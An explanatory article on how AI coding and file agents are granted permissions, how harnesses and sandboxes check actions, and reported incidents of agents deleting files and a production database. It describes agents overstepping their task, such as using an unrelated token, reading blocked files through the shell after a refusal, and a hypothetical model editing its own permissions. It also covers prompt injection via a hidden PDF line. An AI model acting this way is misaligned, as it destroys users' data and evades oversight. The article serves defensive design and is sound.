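# Standing and per-action permissions for AI agents with access to local files, and how the grant limits the damage

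## What an AI agent on a personal computer is permitted to do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, reading the result of each before it chooses the next. A local agent acts on a person's own computer, where it can read, change and delete files, run commands, and use any credentials it finds, such as passwords and access keys. Coding agents are the most common kind, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of their users in the millions. People also use local agents to analyse data, administer machines and sort documents.

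An AI agent on a personal computer can have standing permission, which is granted once and stays in force, or it can need permission for each action. Products commonly combine the two. Deciding what to permit is harder than with an ordinary program, whose programmers fixed in advance what it does with a file. An agent works out its own steps, so the person who gives it a task does not yet know which files it will open or which commands it will run.

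### From a sentence to a changed file

Suppose a person keeps three hundred reports in a folder called Reports, inside Documents. The folder holds drafts, final versions, apparent duplicates and a few PDFs that outsiders sent. The person starts an agent in that folder and types "Tidy up my reports folder."

The user's sentence goes first to the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests and applies permission rules. The harness builds a prompt, the whole text the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's Codex CLI includes in the prompt along with the user's sentence: general instructions, the tools the model may call, a description of which folders are writable and when to ask for permission, any instructions saved by the user, and the current working directory. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs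 on a remote server.

The model returns text, which is either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as read a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Here the first tool call is probably for a list of the files. The harness checks the request against its rules, runs the listing, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then issue tool calls to open some reports and look for dates, then to create a folder named 2024, then to move forty files into it. Each time, the harness acts on the request, the operating system carries it out, and the harness returns the result to the model, which never accesses the disk directly.

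The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, such as "I sorted your reports by year and removed the duplicates." One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls before that message. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the changes it makes on the machine. The closing message may therefore be a poor guide to what happened. The example message mentions in passing a deletion that nobody had explicitly requested.

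Zhong and colleagues distinguish two ways a tool call can reach a file. The harness has built-in tools for common jobs like reading and editing, and it can check the path of every file involved because it implements these tools itself. It also has a shell tool, which can run any program on the computer. For a shell command, the harness can check only the command's text, which may give little indication of which files will change.

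### Whose authority the agent uses

An operating system decides whether a program may open a file by checking which account the program is running under. When a person starts a harness in the usual way, the harness and every command it launches run under that person's account. A request to delete a report comes from the same account whether the person clicked "delete" or the model asked for it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent, states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

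*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability." *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a local agent normally has no principal of its own. Whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it was prompted by the user, a web page or a file. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of an operating system runs.

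The comparison overstates the agent's power in one respect, because an agent under an ordinary account cannot rewrite the operating system without an administrator's rights. But the ordinary account already covers most of what its owner would mind losing, including documents, photographs and saved logins. Li and colleagues also compared agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms. They found that 11 had carried over intact, none of which concerned identity and privilege, and that 65 had no counterpart. They based their verdicts on 84 of the 116 on arguments from documentation and design, so the totals should be treated as approximate.

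The operating system also has no ready place to record which task an agent's action belongs to. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that identity in Linux centres on users and processes and has no built-in concept of "delegation for a specific goal." Linux can determine whether an account may delete a file, but it has no way to represent whether the deletion is part of tidying a folder.

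Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in a Windows preview that is off by default. Each agent runs under a separate account and can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. The user can set its access to "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow". According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the main benefit is that the agent's work can be distinguished from the user's. Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had since made execution containers for agents generally available. A separate account keeps the agent out of much of the user's profile and makes it possible to tell who moved a file, but not whether the user wanted it moved. An agent with access to Documents can also still open everything in that folder, not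 only Reports.

### Grants, and how far they extend

According to teaching slides from UT Austin (2026), any permission system reduces to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. A grant is a recorded decision that settles both by letting an agent perform certain actions on certain resources. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, such as "move and rename files inside Reports" or "run any command."

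A standing permission lets later matching actions run without a new decision. When the agent asks to run the first move command, the person tidying the folder might choose "yes, and don't ask again." According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, giving this answer for a shell command in Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same code repository, so a permission given while sorting today's reports will still apply next month.

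A per-action permission covers only one proposed action, and either a person or a model can decide whether to grant it. For example, the harness shows a request to move one draft into the 2023 folder, the person agrees, and the next move needs a new decision. This gives tight control when each action affects a single file, but an action can be any size. An agent that puts all three hundred moves into one command needs only one approval, and so does an agent that proposes to delete the folder.

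Task-scoped permission lies between standing and per-action permission, and it ends when the task does. An agent asked to tidy the Reports folder may move and rename files there until it finishes, but it needs new permission for a request about invoices the next day. Products more often grant permission for a session, which lasts from starting the agent to closing it, as Claude Code does with approvals for changing files. If someone types an unrelated request into the same window after the tidying is done, the earlier approval still applies.

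How long a grant lasts and how much it covers are separate choices, so a task-scoped permission can be more dangerous than a standing one. An agent with standing permission to list the file names in the Reports folder can do almost no harm, but an agent allowed to run any command until the folder is tidy could erase everything on the disk within a minute.

An agent's scope is what someone decided to let it do, while its reach is everything it can affect from where it runs, including through credentials it can read. Suppose the person's account holds a saved login to the company's document store. The grant may mention only Reports, but if the agent can run a program that uses the login, its reach extends to files on a server that the person had not considered.

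Blast radius is the most damage that one failure can do before something stops it. If the agent can only move and rename files inside Reports, without overwriting any, the worst outcome is a badly muddled folder. If it can delete files there, three hundred reports could be lost, except any that a backup can restore. If it can also use the saved login, colleagues may lose their copies too. If the agent has to ask before every deletion, the user might stop the failure at the first file.

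### Least privilege

The classic rule for choosing a scope, least privilege, comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their first reason was that the rule limits the damage from a mistake. It also makes improper use less likely and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. For the folder of reports, least privilege would mean the agent could move and rename files inside Reports but could not delete anything or use the network.

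Saltzer and Schroeder also asked that a system check every access to every object. They advised scepticism towards proposals that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the remembered result has to change if someone's authority changes. The same caution applies to standing permissions, which are remembered results.

Least privilege assumes that someone can say beforehand what a job needs. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that agents break this assumption because an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. In their example, an agent could draft a report locally from approved records or send the same records to a hosted analysis service. A grant that covers only what the second plan needs is still excessive, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing the records. Similarly, an agent can sort the folder of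 reports by file name without reading them, but to sort by subject it must open them all. If it uses an online classification tool, it must also send the reports to that service.

Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's authority for each task as a set of permitted effects: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and what it may spend. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also recommends basing permissions on the task, so that an agent assigned to fix a failing test does not also gain write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software. Both are design proposals, and Wei and Xiong state that they have not measured how their model works in deployment. In the meantime, a user can ask the agent for a plan first and grant only the permissions the plan requires, though the agent may revise the plan halfway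 through.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but a program can still use its legitimate authority for somebody who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case of this from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The engineers wanted it to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

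Hardy insists that the code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody added the licence. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority to use for which file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy later favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. With capabilities, a user would give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not name it as the output file.

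An agent that reads other people's text is in a similar position to the compiler. One of the PDFs in Reports might contain a line, in white type on a white page, telling any AI assistant to upload the folder to a web address. The PDF's sender has no access to the computer, but the agent has all of the user's access. If the model follows the line, the operating system treats this as an account reading its own files. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent may follow instructions hidden in content it reads as if they came from the user. Li and colleagues call it a confused deputy in the original sense.

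The confused deputy problem is harder to fix in an agent than in the compiler. One of the compiler's file names was built in and the user typed the other, so a redesign could attach a separate authority to each. An agent's model receives the user's request and the contents of the PDF in the same input, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Wei and Xiong add that when an agent delegates work to other agents, each of them becomes another deputy. Limiting each agent does not limit the whole task, since two agents that are each permitted one purchase can make two.

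### Four causes of harm

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but an agent can do harm without one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and gives examples from the company's internal incident log.

The first is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It might take a shared resource for a private test copy, or delete two files in Reports as duplicates although their last pages differ. Mistakes in using a tool also belong here. One agent in the collection of Zhong and colleagues tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is the usual shorthand for that directory.

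An agent overreaches when it understands the goal but goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. "Tidy up my reports folder" is similarly vague. Anthropic treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a vague request to clean up does not authorise mass deletion. Some users will find this fussy because they did want duplicate files deleted, but the agent cannot tell that from the request alone.

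The third cause is prompt injection, and the last is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might use the tidying as a chance to edit its own permission settings. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing file access and found that the model was a cause in 168. It took a wrong action in 130, including 50 in which it expanded the scope of the task, and followed injected instructions in 21. Their categories do not match Anthropic's exactly. The figure for injection is probably too low, because public reports mostly cover harm that people notice, and a user may never notice a stolen password.

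The cause of an agent's bad request matters a good deal for predicting or preventing it, but much less for a working limit on what the agent can do. If the agent cannot delete files in the Reports folder, its request to delete them fails whether it came from a mistake, overzealousness, a planted instruction or a hostile model.

### What an instruction in the prompt can do

A user might type, "Tidy up my reports folder, but don't delete anything." The second clause is worth including because it makes the model less likely to try to delete files, but it doesn't block deletion. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt or a saved instruction file don't change them.

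Li and colleagues explain the weakness of rules in the prompt using an old test for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks each access. Nothing should be able to bypass the monitor, nothing it controls should be able to tamper with it, and it should be simple enough for people to verify. A rule in the prompt fails all three requirements because the model may not follow it, untrusted text in the same input can override it, and nobody can establish in advance how a neural network will treat it.

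The model failed to follow an explicit instruction in 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and in 28, including some of the same cases, the instruction was no longer in the prompt. Instructions can drop out in long sessions because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out an instruction such as "don't delete anything." A better model would not prevent this, because it would not receive the instruction either.

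If the reports have to survive whatever the model outputs, the harness or the operating system must enforce the ban on deletion. Li and colleagues warn that even then, a check protects a file only on the access routes it covers.

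## How a request is checked against a grant

Each time the model proposes a tool call, the harness compares it with stored rules. It then runs the call without asking (allow), pauses for a decision (ask), or refuses it (deny).

### Allow, ask or deny

Suppose the agent tidying the Reports folder proposes a shell command that moves one draft into the 2023 folder. Claude Code checks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule. Anthropic says the first match in that order decides the outcome, and a specific rule gets no priority over a broad one. A person who denies every command starting with `rm`, which deletes files, therefore cannot exempt temporary files by adding an allow rule. Codex produces the same result by applying the strictest of all the matching rules, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

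If no rule matches, the result depends on the kind of action and the session's permission mode. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folder without approval, but it needs approval to move one with a shell command. The harness shows the user the command and waits for a decision.

A plain "yes" covers only the proposed command. If the user answers "yes, and don't ask again", the harness runs the command and also writes a new allow rule to a settings file. When the agent next proposes a matching command, the harness finds the rule and runs the command without a prompt, even if the model's context contains no record of the approval.

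If the user refuses a request and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the agent continues working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the turn. When a script runs an agent unattended, nobody can answer a prompt. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, a guide to its Vibe Code agent, states that the harness then denies every call that needs approval, unless the person who launched the agent chose to approve everything. Claude Code also denies such calls by default in unattended runs.

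A single shell line can join several commands, so an unapproved command could run alongside an approved one. Claude Code and Codex both split simple chains and check each command separately. If the user has allowed one command and the agent joins a deletion to it, the deletion still needs its own permission. When a user permanently approves a joined line in Claude Code, it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. If a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex checks its rules against the whole script as one command. Claude Code asks the user for approval if it can't fully parse a command.

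### Five properties of a grant

Choosing "don't ask again" creates a rule with five properties: the actions it covers, the resources it covers, how long it lasts, the context it is tied to, and who decides.

The wording of a rule can greatly change which actions it covers. In Claude Code, an asterisk in a shell rule stands for any text. A rule for `git log *` covers only viewing a project's history, but `git *` covers everything the version-control program Git can do, including publishing changes to a server.

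Resources are usually files, folders or web addresses. Symbolic links complicate the check because they are file names that point to a file somewhere else. Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the link and the file it points to match, but it applies a deny rule if either one matches. A link inside the Reports folder therefore can't extend a permission for that folder to a payroll file elsewhere on the disk.

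A grant's duration can be one action, one session, or until somebody deletes the rule. Its context is where or in what circumstances it applies. Claude Code normally ties a saved shell approval to the code repository where the user gave it, while Codex saves its rule in the user's personal settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, found that a saved Codex rule still worked in other projects. The rule included the start of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval.

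The user does not always decide whether an agent may take an action. In some modes a second model reviews actions, and a company's administrator can set rules that employees cannot override. A downloaded code project can also contain a settings file with allow rules written by a stranger. Claude Code ignores those allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

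Standing and per-action permission are the two ends of a range. Vibe Code's terminal prompt lets the user allow an action once, allow it for the rest of the session, always allow it, or deny it. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* describes a similar choice in the company's data-science assistant, where the user can allow an action once, for the session or for the project. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that users of the company's code editor, VS Code, can turn off approvals for one session or for every workspace.

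None of these menus has an "until this task is finished" option. Zhang and colleagues discuss two research systems that come closer. Progent derives a policy from the user's current request, and PAuth limits authority to what the current task justifies. Claude Code's plan mode does not provide a task-scoped grant, although the user approves a plan that the agent proposes. Approval switches the whole session to another mode, and that mode's ordinary rules apply to every later action, including those not in the plan.

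An ordinary message can also be a grant. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, a user can clear some blocked actions by telling the agent to go ahead. According to Anthropic, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. The approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones.

### What different products store

Zhang and colleagues examined how eight coding agents reuse a user's approval. They traced each agent's source code from the approval of one action to the harness's check of a later one. They then tested their reading of the code by changing one detail of an action at a time and recording whether the harness prompted the user again. Four of the eight stored reusable allow rules: Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and the open-source agents Goose and OpenCode.

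| Product and approval | What a later request must match | Where the approval applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command | The command or pattern named in the prompt | Later sessions in the same repository |
| Claude Code, file edit | The file changes named in the prompt | The current session only |
| Codex, shell command | The start of the command | Later sessions, including other projects |
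| Gemini CLI, shell command | The command's root, usually the program's name | Later sessions |
| Goose, tool call | The tool's name | Later sessions |
| OpenCode, shell command | The exact command | The same project |

The rows for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation and the others from Zhang and colleagues, who mostly examined releases from September 2026. The repository rule has exceptions on Windows and outside a Git repository, where Claude Code stores the approval elsewhere.

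Suppose the agent writes a program called `runner.py` to rename the reports, and the user permanently approves the command `python3 runner.py`. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, Codex stores both words, so the approval covers only later commands that begin with those words. Gemini CLI stores only `python3`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Goose stores the name of its shell tool, so the user has approved every shell command. OpenCode would ask again if the agent added even one option to the command.

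A narrow rule limits what the user has agreed to, but it produces more prompts. If the agent moves three hundred reports with a separate command for each, an exact-match rule leaves the user with three hundred prompts, because each command has a different file name. Broad rules remove most of those prompts by approving actions the user has never seen.

Users can't be expected to know how each harness matches commands, so what the prompt shows matters. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Codex may suggest a prefix for the user to approve, and OpenAI advises reading it carefully before accepting. The resulting rule can still be broad, because Codex lets a user accept `python3` alone as the prefix.

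### Why a rule about a command is not a rule about files

Suppose the user adds a rule that blocks the agent from reading `salaries.xlsx`. The harness can enforce this on its built-in read tool, but a program started by a shell command runs with the user's access and can still open the file.

Claude Code now also applies its file rules to shell commands that it recognises as reading or editing files, and to files named as a command's input or output. Anthropic's documentation now lists `cat`, which prints a file, among the commands covered, although UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* describes it as a way around a rule against reading. The rules still don't cover a search of a whole folder that doesn't name the protected file, or a script that opens the file directly.

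Of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 77 involved a shell command that bypassed a policy on built-in tools. In some, the harness blocked the agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, and the agent then read the same file through the shell. This can happen without an attacker, because the model receives the refusal as an error and may try another way to finish its task.

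Harness makers have put considerable work into filtering shell commands. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 120 in Codex and 122 in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, whose filter has 5,600 lines of code. Cursor, another coding agent, had no default rules. But all of these filters check commands by their text.

Different commands can have the same effect. A rule against `rm` stops the most common way of deleting a file, but other programs can also delete files, as can a few lines of code in almost any programming language. Anthropic cautions that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command its model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

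The same command can also have different effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a software project, which can read the user's login key and alter command-line settings if the project depends on a malicious package. The approval prompt would show only the harmless-looking build command, so neither the filter nor a person reading carefully could detect the attack.

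The permission for `python3 runner.py` has this weakness even where the harness requires an exact match, because the rule records the program's name but not its contents. If the agent later edits `runner.py` so that it deletes old drafts, the command still matches. Zhong and colleagues attributed 52 of their reports to filters that could not judge a command's effect. Because people chose which problems to report, the collection shows that these failures happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

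Some harnesses add special checks for commands whose effects are easy to underestimate. `find` usually searches for files, but it has an option that deletes whatever it finds. In Claude Code, a general permission for `find` does not cover that option, so the user still has to approve it in Manual mode. But the harness's developers have to anticipate each such option, and nobody can list the effects of every program an agent might run or write.

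The effect of a missed match depends on what the harness does next. In Manual mode, if a deny rule doesn't match an unfamiliar form of deletion, the user will usually still get a prompt, because no allow rule covers it either. In a mode that skips prompts, the command runs. A mistake in an allow rule is worse in this respect, because the rule is meant to avoid prompting the user.

Rules about command text catch common mistakes and spare people from repeatedly approving harmless commands. If a file must stay out of reach whatever command the agent uses, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a process can use.

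### What the agent can touch and when it must ask

A sandbox determines what the agent can access, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for permission.

Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox can restrict commands to reading, allow them to write in the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders), or impose no limits. The approval policy can require a decision for all but known safe commands, require one only for actions that go beyond the sandbox, or never stop to ask. An agent that never asks can still be more restricted than one that asks before each action. In a read-only sandbox, the first cannot change any files, while the second, with no sandbox, could change any file if the user agrees.

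OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes three modes that combine these settings. Claude Code has six modes, which mainly determine when the agent asks for permission. Its sandbox is a separate setting and, according to UT Austin, is off by default.

| Mode | What normally runs without asking the user | What happens to other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading in the working folder and commands recognised as read-only | The user decides |
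| Claude Code: acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user decides |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits to the project's source | The user or a second model decides on other commands; edits wait for an approved plan |
| Claude Code: auto | Reading and most file edits in the working folder | A second model decides |
| Claude Code: dontAsk | What Manual mode runs, plus whatever the user's rules allow | The harness refuses |
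| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Deny rules still block, and a few dangerous deletions still need approval |
| Codex: Ask for approval | Reading, editing and routine commands in the workspace | The user decides |
| Codex: Approve for me | The same as Ask for approval | A reviewing model decides |
| Codex: Full access | Everything, including network use | No sandbox or approval step remains |

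Claude Code's acceptEdits mode approves edits, as its name suggests, but also the shell commands that move, copy and delete files inside the working folder. Someone who chose it so the agent could freely edit documents in the Reports folder would also have let it delete them without asking.

Recent versions of Claude Code have moved away from asking a person by default. New sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A user's own ask rules still produce prompts in this mode. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every shell command, until the user leaves auto mode. Otherwise, a careless "don't ask again" from months before would let those commands skip the second model's review.

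In Codex, "Approve for me" and "Ask for approval" use the same sandbox with the same workspace boundary, and differ only in who reviews a request to cross it. The reviewer can approve such a request, so the boundary is not a fixed limit on what the agent can eventually do.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, and worked out who had to take part for each one to happen. In both of Codex's reviewed modes, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and under Full access all 599 were. But in the reviewed modes, 279 of the 597 needed the user or the reviewing model to take part, while under Full access the agent could bring about every outcome alone.

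A user who approves every request in "Ask for approval" has therefore given the agent nearly as much power as Full access would. Chen and colleagues gave every possible outcome equal weight, regardless of how likely it was. They also counted a reviewer as a second party even if it reviewed requests carelessly. Their figures show how much of Codex's protection depends on the reviewer's refusals, but not how well the reviewer decides what to refuse.

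A comparison of planning modes shows why a restriction has to cover the shell. OpenCode's Plan mode limits the built-in editing tools but leaves the shell available, and the agent could cause the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Chen and colleagues also found ways for commands to get past the approval checks in Codex and OpenCode, and reported them privately to the developers in September 2026. In Codex, the agent could delete files inside the workspace without review, but the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace until a reviewer approved them. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell commands, so a command that got past the check could delete files outside the project without the user's approval.

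## What local access can reach, and what has gone wrong

A permission rule usually names a project folder, but an agent's commands run under an account that can open far more. Unless a sandbox restricts them, those commands can affect the project, the rest of the machine, folders shared with other computers, and company systems that accept a login saved on the disk. Agents often get from one of these to the next without defeating any security measure, because a badly quoted path, a link between folders or a forgotten access key can be enough.

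### The project folder

An agent starts in the project folder, so it can do harm there without crossing any boundary. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six harnesses and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write anywhere in the project without asking. Under that rule, an agent working in the Reports folder could overwrite all three hundred reports.

Besides the work itself, a project folder may contain passwords, typically in a file named `.env`, and settings that control what the user's editor is allowed to run. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents overwriting credential files, changing an editor's security settings and discarding work not yet saved to the project's history. One Cursor user wanted the agent to clear out duplicate files, so they turned off deletion protection, which covered every file. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

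Git offers some protection because it can restore any version of a file that the user has saved to it. But it keeps that history in a `.git` folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite this folder like any other. Git also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or confidential. A copy of the history on another server is safer, as long as it is recent.

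### The rest of the machine

Agents often have a good reason to work outside the project folder. Programs read their settings from the user's home directory, package managers install software in directories that every project uses, and people keep related work in several places. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent corrupted a settings file while installing a server that would give it extra tools, then deleted the file, along with every saved server configuration and token. Another agent, trying to fix a missing component, removed the user's entire set of tools for building software. Both jobs probably required changes outside the project, so a strict limit to the project folder would have prevented the damage but also stopped the agents from doing the work.

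Agents can also reach files outside their task by accident. On the command line, a path is text, and the shell interprets its spaces, quotation marks and symbols before it acts. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked Codex for a script to remove `pycache` folders, which hold temporary files that Python can recreate. The script put a backslash before the quotation marks around a path. Some command-line programs accept this, but the script passed its command from PowerShell to the older Windows command interpreter, which handles those characters differently. The command deleted everything on the F: drive, including project files. The story comes from a single Reddit post.

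Approving each action gives little protection against this kind of slip. The prompt would have shown the user a script that deletes folders, which is what the user had asked for. An agent can also choose the wrong folder and then write a correct command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

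Personal files may be stored where an agent doesn't expect them. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user reports losing about 240 GB after asking Codex to move some downloaded source code from the C: drive to the D: drive. The user had earlier redirected the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to D: because it had more space, so an agent that treated D: as a spare drive would have been wrong. The user's account is the only evidence of what happened.

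The most detailed case of a file path leading somewhere unexpected is from September 2026, and it too rests on one person's account, a Reddit post that was no longer online when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror.

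SecurityLab's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of what happened next. An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. The agent's script did not treat them as links, so it followed them and deleted the files there.

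The script logged 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. The mirror accounted for 7,332 of them, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished, so nothing interrupted the deletion.

The developer could not restore the files from Git either, because the script had also damaged the `.git` folder. InternetUA reports that Git still listed thousands of files but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server. SecurityLab notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

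The developer's instruction covered only the copy, but the agent also had access to the original. SecurityLab does not report which permission mode was in force, and it might have made little difference. A prompt would have shown a script that appeared to delete the old mirror, as the developer wanted. The developer would have had to notice how the script handled junctions to refuse it. Claude Code checks where a link leads, but not for every file a running script opens. Its built-in sandbox was no help to a typical Windows user because, according to SecurityLab, it requires WSL2, an optional Linux environment.

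### Synced and network folders

A folder synced by Dropbox or iCloud looks like any other folder on the computer. An agent needs no password to change it, because the syncing program has already logged in. If the agent deletes a file there, the syncing program normally repeats the deletion on the server and on the user's other devices. Blocking the agent's network access would not prevent this, because the syncing program makes the connection. The reports Zhong and colleagues collected include one of an agent destroying a user's iCloud documents.

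These services may also keep old versions of files, which can matter more than anything the agent does afterwards. Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, posted an example on X, along with his conversation with Claude. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the incident to 4 November. Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted deleting his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

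Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude as blaming its "own carelessness". Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, which, as Cross points out, Claude could not reach. An agent that could also log in to the Dropbox account might have been able to delete the old versions too.

Cross notes that Baude has not said publicly which model he used or which program connected it to his files. The deletion may have run under a standing permission, or he may have approved a long script before he went to lunch. Either way, the model had more access than the job required, because renumbering one set of notes doesn't take the ability to delete a syllabus.

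A second user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* also avoided permanent loss. This user asked Codex to move a project folder and then found that other files stored beside it were gone. The user restored them from network storage and Syncthing, a program that keeps copies of files on several machines. Syncing alone does not guarantee recovery, because it also copies deletions. Recovery requires an older version of the files or a machine that has not yet synced the deletion.

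Shared drives on an office server give an agent access to other people's work. They too appear as ordinary folders, and a deletion there affects colleagues immediately. The server may limit what each account can do, but the limits are usually the same for a person and for an agent using that person's account.

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished season a few weeks before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources said an AI agent with access to the shared production server had deleted it. The backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the whole season again.

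TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. That could mean a person deleted the files or gave an agent access it should not have had. Tom's Hardware found no reports of what the agent's job was, though it could evidently handle files. The claim that an agent was involved depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources, so it is less well established than the loss and the failed backup.

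### Company systems opened by a saved login

Many programs that connect to a company's systems save a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password, so that the user does not have to log in each time. The token is often in a file that the user's account can read, so the agent can read it too. A server that receives a valid token normally carries out the request whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. If a program on the machine is already logged in, the agent can run that program without looking for the token.

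The best-documented example involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is a separate setup for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

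To do that, the agent needed access to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database, the live records that PocketOS's customers depended on.

The deletion took nine seconds. By Crane's account, Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup he could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

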